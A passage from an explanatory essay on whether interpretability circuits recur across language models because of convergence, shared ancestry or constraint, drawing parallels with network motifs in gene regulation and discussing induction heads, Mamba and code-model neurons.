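Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key can lead unrelated models to the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one on which they all gave the same answer. Correlated errors are therefore a good reason not to assume that r is zero for circuits in models from different developers, but they don't provide a value for it.

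### Published circuits are a sample too

The evidence for the broader claim that circuits in general tend to be universal consists of circuits that someone found, understood and published, which are unlikely to be typical. Critics have raised the same objection to the examples in Uri Alon's textbook on systems biology. A mechanism that nobody understands can't appear in a textbook, so a book full of intelligible mechanisms is weak evidence that all of biology is intelligible.

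Circuit researchers select what they study at several stages. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that were simple enough for small models and had already been studied. They think harder tasks, which allow more varied algorithms, may well show different trends. Bhardia and colleagues restricted some of their analyses to the models in which a few heads stood out. Zhong and colleagues compared clocks and pizzas only in networks with nearly perfect circles. These choices were sensible, but they all favour neat circuits.

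An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 30 out of 100 behaviours depend on compact circuits and 70 on diffuse ones, which are spread across the network. Researchers find 24 of the compact circuits (80 per cent) and 7 of the diffuse ones (10 per cent). If compact circuits recur in 90 per cent of models and diffuse ones in 40 per cent, the circuits they publish will recur in 79 per cent of models on average, compared with 55 per cent for all 100. Nobody knows whether compact circuits recur more often, and if they don't, this kind of selection biases the estimate very little.

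The remedy is to sample behaviours as well as models. The researcher lists tasks that the models can do, draws some at random, and reports the result for every task drawn, including those for which no circuit was found. For a claim about circuits in general, the prevalence bound then depends on the number of tasks drawn. If five randomly chosen circuits all prove universal, the bound implies that at least 55 per cent of the circuits on the list are universal.

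### A small budget and a large one

A researcher who can't train models should begin by choosing between depth and breadth. The ten PolyPythias runs at one size can establish a prevalence of up to 74 per cent for one recipe. For a claim about language models from different developers, a better plan is:

1. Fix the definition of the circuit, the search method and the rule for excluding faulty models, using a model that will not count towards the result.
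2. Choose one base model of similar size from each of eight other families, checking their histories and, where the architectures allow, testing their weights for common descent.
3. Add a second model from three of the families to see whether relatives agree.
4. Run the same search on all 11 models, with a few hundred prompts each.
5. Report the result by family, including any models in which the search failed.

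If all eight families have the circuit, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 69 per cent of comparable families have it. This bound holds only if the eight resemble a random sample, which is doubtful because researchers can examine only models whose developers release the weights. If two families lack the circuit, the remaining effort should go into testing other models from those two families, at different sizes and with and without instruction tuning.

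With a large budget, the researcher can train models for the study and vary one property at a time. An obvious design is to train four seeds of each combination of four datasets and four architectures, for 64 models. If all 64 have the circuit and are effectively independent, the bound is 95 per cent. But if the dataset alone determines whether the circuit forms, the study has only four independent observations and the bound is 47 per cent. Training one seed of each combination of 16 datasets and four architectures would also take 64 runs, and would raise the bound in that case to 83 per cent.

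A pilot study can show how to divide the budget. Let C be the cost of preparing a new recipe, c the cost of each training run, and r the correlation between runs of the same recipe. The most efficient number of runs per recipe is about

√((C / c) × (1 − r) / r).

If a new recipe costs as much to prepare as four training runs, the best number of runs per recipe is two when r is 0.5 and one when r is 0.8. Training eight recipes with two seeds each would give a rough first estimate of r. The researcher should also set aside several public models from other developers until the end, because models trained by one team will reflect that team's habits, even if they cover many datasets and architectures.

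## Separating convergence from shared ancestry and constraint

If a reliable search finds a circuit in a well-chosen sample of models far more often than a suitable null model predicts, coincidence is no longer a serious explanation. Shared ancestry, constraint and convergence all remain possible, and counting more copies won't separate them. Biologists reached the same point with network motifs soon after 2002, and several groups turned from measuring how common the motifs were to studying where they came from and what they did.

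### Copied or invented again

Genes duplicate often, so a yeast cell with 48 feed-forward loops might have acquired one loop and then copied it. Alternatively, unrelated genes might have come together in the same pattern many times. Conant and Wagner (2003), in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*, tested which had happened. They treated two circuits as copies only if every gene in one resembled the gene at the same position in the other. They then sorted the circuits into families of copies and calculated

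A = 1 − C/n,

where n is the number of circuits and C is the number of families. A is 0 if every circuit arose independently and close to 1 if all of them descend from one ancestor. Yeast has many duplicate genes, so some circuits will look related by chance, and a permutation test showed how many families to expect.

| Circuit | Number found | Families | Families expected by chance | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
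| Yeast feed-forward loop | 48 | 44 | 46.8 ± 1.9 | 0.08 |
| Yeast bi-fan | 542 | 435 | 469.0 ± 37.7 | 0.18 |
| *E. coli* feed-forward loop | 11 | 11 | not needed | not needed |
| *E. coli* bi-fan | 27 | 27 | not needed | not needed |

Five of the yeast loops formed one family, and the other 43 had no relatives. Conant and Wagner concluded that the circuits had evolved repeatedly, which they thought made "a strong case for their optimal design".

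The evidence for repeated evolution is good, but Conant and Wagner's criterion for a copy was strict. Ward and Thornton (2007), in *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity*, showed that it can miss circuits produced by genome duplication. An ancestor of baker's yeast duplicated its whole genome about 100 million years ago. When a regulator's gene duplicates, both copies at first bind to the same targets, so every pair of those targets forms a bi-fan with the two regulators. The targets need not resemble one another, and the criterion would then treat the bi-fans as unrelated. Among pairs of regulators with unusually many shared targets, Ward and Thornton traced almost a fifth of the bi-fans to the yeast duplication, and about 19 per cent of the feed-forward loops directly to it. Most of the structures they studied had other origins.

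The number of loops is also a poor measure of how often loops arose independently. In their data, just 43 pairs of regulators accounted for 1,773 loops, 61 per cent of the total. If two regulators already share 40 targets, one new connection between them creates 40 loops at once.

Estimates of the role of duplication in gene networks vary widely. *Copies are key for gene networks* (Holding, 2004) reports research by Sarah Teichmann and Madan Babu in which duplication followed by divergence could explain up to 90 per cent of the interactions. *Horizontal gene transfer and the evolution of transcriptional regulation in Escherichia coli* attributes only 5 to 8 per cent of interactions to duplication within the *E. coli* lineage, and another 6 to 9 per cent to the independent evolution of similar regulation. The second estimate leaves out older duplications, so the two conflict less than they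 seem. Anyone who claims independent origins therefore has to specify how far back the independence goes.

Even proving that the circuits arose independently would not show that they are useful, because the same constraint can produce them each time. In the yeast network that Konagurthu and Lesk analysed, 961 of the 997 feed-forward loops shared their first two genes with other loops, and these 961 fell into 114 clusters. If connected hubs tend to share targets for any reason, such loops will arise repeatedly without selection for any of them.

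### Conserved or merely present

If selection preserves a motif, its genes should tend to survive or disappear together as species diverge. Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola (2005), in *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs*, tested this by comparing baker's yeast with four related species. For each three-gene pattern, they counted the species that had some but not all of its genes. This count runs from 0, if the genes always occur together or not at all, to 4.

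The 481 copies of over-represented patterns scored about the same as the full set of 9,962 connected patterns (p = 0.35), while genes picked at random had clearly different scores. Interacting genes therefore tend to stay together, but there was no sign that belonging to a motif strengthens this tendency.

This is weaker evidence against selection than it may seem, because the test tracks genes and not connections, and a species could keep all three genes but rewire them. A pattern can also be useful without being old. *Evolutionary conservation and over-representation of functionally enriched network patterns* reports that the yeast patterns most associated with particular functions consist mainly of recently evolved genes. In humans, *The impact of whole genome duplications on the human gene regulatory networks* reports that feed-forward loops created by whole-genome duplication are strongly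 conserved, while those involving regulators from smaller duplications are about as common as the null model predicts. The conserved loops began as by-products of copying, but something seems to have preserved them since, so shared ancestry and usefulness can both help explain the same circuit.

Mazurie and colleagues' case studies are stronger evidence against the idea that every motif has a function. Two yeast regulators, PDR1 and PDR3, form eight feed-forward loops with genes that help the cell resist toxic substances. A loop can filter brief signals only if the first regulator controls the second and the two act jointly on the target. PDR1 and PDR3 respond to different signals, the link between them is weak, and there is no evidence that they cooperate. They are also duplicates, so Mazurie and colleagues think the loops are a by-product of their common origin and serve no function. In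 another pathway, three proteins always act as a single complex. The network diagram shows them as separate parts, which creates three motifs that don't exist in the cell.

### The same wiring with different behaviour

Explaining a circuit's recurrence by its usefulness also requires its copies to do the same thing. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, simulated five versions of the bi-fan using equations for the level of each molecule. Two had identical wiring, with only activating connections, but performed different logical operations. In one, a target gene switched on only if both regulators were present (an AND gate), while in the other either regulator was enough (an OR gate).

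Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, examined every possible three-gene circuit in a model where genes are either on or off. Each gene's rule gives an on-or-off value for each of the eight possible states of the three genes, so a circuit is defined by 24 values, and there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 circuits but only 104 distinct wirings. They defined a function as a starting state and the stable state that the circuit reaches from it, or a set of such pairs that one circuit can perform. Every wiring could perform at least 12 functions, and 77 per cent of all functions could be performed by more than one wiring.

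Their definition leaves out timing, which matters a lot for feed-forward loops. By this measure the loop has 64 possible functions, the same 64 as three unconnected genes. The result is good evidence that wiring rarely determines a circuit's final state, but it doesn't test whether the loop filters brief signals well. Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, used broader measures, such as the variety of repeating cycles a wiring can produce, and concluded that wiring does determine fundamental properties of a circuit's behaviour.

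Two neural networks could have the same wiring diagram but use it for different computations. They would then share no function that convergence could explain, so researchers should establish what the circuit computes in each model before they ask why it recurs.

### Evolution with and without the supposed reason

Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues came closest to testing the selection hypothesis itself in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology* (2019). Randomised networks would have to preserve every influence on wiring except selection, which they considered nearly impossible, so they simulated evolution with and without selection for the function that the feed-forward loop supposedly serves.

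The simulated cells had to respond to a lasting signal but not to one that ended after ten minutes. A feed-forward loop can do this if its target gene needs both the direct and the indirect signal, because a brief signal has ended on the direct path by the time it has travelled along the indirect one. Xiong and colleagues compared this condition with three controls: one where brief signals occurred but responding to them did little harm, one with no brief signals, and one with no selection.

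Loops that needed both signals evolved often in the fittest populations under selection, and much less often in all three controls. When Xiong and colleagues altered the evolved loops so that one signal was enough, fitness fell. Loops without this logic were common even in the controls, because random DNA contains about one weak binding site for a regulator near any given gene. Counting loops by their wiring alone would have mixed these accidental loops with the useful ones.

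The simulation also produced an unexpected second solution to the same task. When the signal could not act on the target gene directly, many populations evolved a "diamond", in which the signal activates two regulators, one fast and one slow, and the target needs both. Diamonds evolved even more often when there were no brief signals from outside, apparently because they also suppress random fluctuations within the cell.

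A simulation can show that selection can produce a circuit, but not that it did so in the ancestors of yeast. Experiments on living cells are the best reply to the sceptics. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003) studied the feed-forward loop that controls the use of the sugar arabinose in *E. coli*. The genes switched on after a delay when the signal appeared but switched off promptly when it disappeared, as the filtering hypothesis predicts. A comparable system without the loop had no such delay. Together with the simulation, this is fairly good evidence that filtering is one reason one type of loop exists. It doesn't apply to the eight loops of PDR1 and PDR3, where the conditions for filtering are missing.

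A circuit may also be common because evolution can reach it easily. *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks* (Widder, Solé and Macía, 2012) calculated how likely each type of feed-forward loop is to perform each possible function. The shape of that distribution correlated well with how common the type is in nature. Training may have a similar bias. If two circuits would serve a neural network equally well, gradient descent will probably find one more often than the other.

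### Four experiments on networks

Researchers can retrain neural networks, so they can carry out the experiments that Xiong and colleagues had to simulate because biologists can't rerun the evolution of yeast.

To test for shared ancestry, researchers can train models from independent seeds on data that don't overlap. They can start by removing duplicated passages from one collection of documents and dividing it in half. A stricter test uses different sources, such as court records for one model and novels for another. The models also should not learn from a common teacher model. Web pages increasingly contain text written by language models, so two apparently separate datasets may both contain output from the same one. Comparing models trained separately in this way is the counterpart of the critics' 2004 proposal to compare diverse organisms that need the same function.

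A test for constraint should compare two changes to the architecture, one that makes the circuit harder to form and one that makes it easier. If these changes affect when or whether the circuit appears, the architecture matters. That alone doesn't show that the circuit is unavoidable, since a circuit learned because it is useful also needs an architecture that can support it.

The third experiment trains models under conditions where the circuit would be useless and checks that it is absent. The control that removes repeated phrases but keeps the text readable is one example. Xiong and colleagues followed the same principle when they removed the reward for filtering but kept everything else, including mutation, the same.

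Finally, researchers can block the circuit throughout training and measure the cost:

cost = loss with the circuit blocked − loss with a comparable part blocked,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the loss is 3.25 when training penalises the circuit and 3.12 when it penalises an equally active set of unrelated components. The cost is then 0.13. Removing a circuit after training is a different test, because the rest of the model has learned to rely on it. If blocking costs nothing, the researcher should look for a replacement, such as a neural equivalent of the diamond. A replacement that works equally well would show that the task requires the function but not this particular circuit.

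The second and third experiments are more informative together. In the invented results below, each cell gives the number of training runs in which the circuit formed.

| Circuit useful, ordinary architecture | Circuit useless, ordinary architecture | Circuit useful, altered architecture | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Convergence across both designs |
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Convergence that depends on the ordinary design |
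| 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Constraint |

These experiments need fewer runs than a claim about prevalence does, because the expected differences are large. If the circuit forms in all three runs where it is useful and in none of the three where it is useless, randomly shuffling the labels would produce that split 1 time in 20. With five runs on each side, the chance falls to 1 in 252. But if all the runs use the same dataset, they still count as a single family in the design effect for any claim about other data.

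### Induction heads

No language-model circuit has had more of this kind of scrutiny than the induction circuit. Suppose a story mentions "Inspector Varga" and, some pages later, "Inspector" again. If each word is one token, the circuit works as follows:

1. At "Varga", a previous-token head in an earlier layer records that the preceding token was "Inspector".
2. At the second "Inspector", an induction head in a later layer searches for a position with that record.
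3. It finds "Varga" and copies it forward, which makes "Varga" a more likely next word.

The second head reads what the first has written, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to build the circuit this way.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformer language models, from tiny attention-only models to one with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th.

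They then changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. In the altered design, each key also contains some of the previous token's key:

new key = s × this token's key + (1 − s) × previous token's key,

where training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. The keys now carry the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models, which had shown no abrupt improvement before, now had one, and in deeper models it came earlier. This is the architectural experiment in its easier direction, and the result matches what the proposed mechanism predicts.

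Coincidence doesn't explain why the heads form in so many models within such a narrow period of training, or why their formation shifts as predicted when the design changes. Inherited weights can't be the general explanation, because the heads form anew in separate training runs. The transformer architecture affects whether and when the heads can form, but it doesn't make them unavoidable, since they are absent at the start of training.

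Shared training data is harder to rule out. Olsson and colleagues' models all came from one company, and most other language models learn from much the same web text. Training models on disjoint sets of documents would show whether particular texts are responsible for induction heads, but the sets would still have repeated names and phrases in common, as nearly all natural text does. If that repetition causes induction heads, their recurrence is convergence, because any model that learns to predict natural text encounters it.

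Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the role of that regularity in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*. During training, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted correctly. The text still contained repetitions, but the models gained nothing directly from copying them. They developed fewer and weaker induction heads, which is good evidence that usefulness contributes to the heads' formation. Some heads still formed, and they may have done so because they helped with other tokens.

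### What induction heads are useful for

Sahin and colleagues' models still did about as well as ordinary models on in-context tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt. This finding adds to a debate over how directly induction heads are involved in in-context learning, for which Trott points to two other 2025 papers.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". They removed heads from trained models and found that performance on tasks taught by a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Feucht and colleagues found a second kind of induction head, which copies the meaning of a whole word instead of its individual tokens. When they removed the token-copying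 heads, models tended to paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

These results don't contradict the finding that the heads recur. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a long passage helps prediction, and many of those gains come from literal repetition, whereas the later studies often used tasks that require more than copying. But the results do affect the explanation for why the heads recur. There is good support for the claim that models form induction heads because text repeats itself, but for many kinds of in-context learning, it is doubtful that models form the heads because that learning requires them. The blocking experiment would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that could not copy would do worse on repeated names even if it still learned new tasks from examples.

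### Transformers and Mamba

All the models so far are transformers. A more demanding test of constraint uses a network without attention, such as Mamba, a language model that processes text in order and updates a running summary, or state, at every token. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with the transformer Pythia-160M.

"Towards Universality: Studying Mechanistic Similarity Across Language Model Architectures" compares a Pythia model with a Mamba model, using sparse autoencoders trained on every layer of both. For each Pythia feature, it finds the Mamba feature whose activity correlates with it most strongly over a million tokens. It then repeats the search with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with new autoencoders for the original Pythia model.

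| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from new autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| Features of a Pythia model with another seed | 0.725 |
| Features of Mamba | 0.681 |
| A random autoencoder with matching size and sparsity | Under 1% chance of exceeding 0.196 |

Changing the seed lowers the average by 0.081 from the top figure, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only another 0.044. The second figure may slightly understate the drop, because Mamba has twice as many layers, which gave the search more candidates. Even so, architecture seems to make surprisingly little difference to the features autoencoders find.

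However, many of the best matches are between very simple features. Features with correlations near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, and more complex features usually match less closely. Both models use the same tokenizer, so they receive identical inputs. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders can extract single-token features even from random transformers. Two untrained models might therefore share many such features, so comparing them would give a better baseline than using a random autoencoder.

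Wang and colleagues also looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. They gave the model sequences of the form A B … A and patched its internal state to find what the prediction of B depended on. Layer 17 mattered most. A built-in convolution in that layer mixes each token with the three before it, which brings A and B together. The state stores the combination, and the model uses the second A to retrieve B from it.

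At this level of description, Mamba uses the same algorithm as transformers, storing a token with its predecessor and then looking it up, but the components are quite different. The convolution replaces the previous-token head, much as the altered keys did in Olsson and colleagues' work, and no attention head does the retrieval. Mamba also stores the information at the token after B, one position late. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in an early look at the drink-sentence task. Nothing in the architecture requires the delay, and they don't know why it happens.

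The comparison shows that the algorithm doesn't depend on attention, so a constraint specific to transformers can't explain it. But the two circuits are analogous only in the researchers' description of them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify the similarity.

### How much could shared data explain?

Both models learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text, as did the second Pythia model. Since the data were the same in every comparison, the three averages reveal nothing about how much the data contributed. Measuring that contribution requires another Pythia model trained on different text:

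data effect = similarity with the same data − similarity with different data,

where the architecture is the same in both comparisons. Researchers would have to test all the models on the same new passages, and keep the tokenizer the same at first.

The similarity between the models should drop only slightly if the second model trains on documents from the other half of the same collection. A large drop would mean that the models share features because of particular texts, which is a case of shared ancestry. A larger drop would be unsurprising if the second model trained only on computer code, because it would have a different task. Some shared features would disappear because code contains no hymns or newspaper reports.

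Shared data could explain much of the feature similarity, particularly for features tied to single tokens or recurring phrases. It is a less convincing explanation of the induction circuits, because other text corpora also contain repetition and the two architectures had to use different components to exploit it. Still, testing a Mamba model trained on unrelated text would provide much better evidence than this argument.

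### Task, language and model

*What, Where, and How* uses a crossed design to separate some of these influences. It compares two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and imports. For each concept, it identifies the neurons that respond when a keyword plays its proper role, then removes those that also respond to the word in a comment or quoted text. The remaining fraction measures how much circuitry is specific to the concept.

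| Measurement | Comparison between models | Comparison between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts have the most specific circuitry | Rankings correlate at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust | Rust has two to three times as much as Python in both models |
| Where that circuitry is strongest | Layers 17 to 19 in Qwen, 6 to 7 in DeepSeek | Similar within each model |
| Neurons shared by equivalent Python and Rust constructs | DeepSeek shares 1.94 times as many as Qwen | Six of seven pairs pass the threshold in Qwen, and all seven in DeepSeek |

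The location hardly changes with the language but differs by about 12 layers between models. The paper attributes the consistency across languages to the task and the difference between models to the model. Attributing the difference to the model is reasonable if "the model" includes its data, design and seed, which is how the paper defines it.

The first attribution needs more caution because "determined by the task" means only that the two models agree, and two models could agree because they learned from similar public code. The rankings also share less than half of their variance (0.67² ≈ 0.45). The paper links a concept's score to how ambiguous its keyword is. Keywords such as "for" and "if" occur in ordinary English comments, while others rarely do. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the prompts, and running an untrained model on the same prompts would show how much.

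The causal tests covered only Python in Qwen. Removing the specific neurons had the expected effect clearly for four of seven concepts and marginally for two. For the keyword "break", removing random neurons had a larger effect.

A third model would help, but the choice of model matters. One trained by another company on the same public code would mainly test differences between developers. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of shared data, researchers would need two models of the same design trained on code from sources that don't overlap, such as two companies' private archives.

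### Observations that would count against each explanation

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same circuit, so evidence against one is not automatically evidence for another.

| Explanation of the recurrence | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Coincidence | The circuit keeps appearing in new models, under a definition fixed beforehand |
| Inherited weights | It forms in models trained from independent seeds |
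| Shared data or a shared teacher | It forms equally often in models with no teacher in common and data from unrelated sources |
| Architectural constraint | It is absent from untrained models, and from trained models of the same design whose data make it useless |
| An artefact of the search or the diagram | The same search does not find it in networks built to do the task another way |
| Convergence because the circuit is useful | It forms just as often where it is useless, or blocking it during training costs no more than blocking comparable parts |
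| Convergence because the circuit is easy to reach | Models that start training with an equally good rival circuit abandon it for this one |
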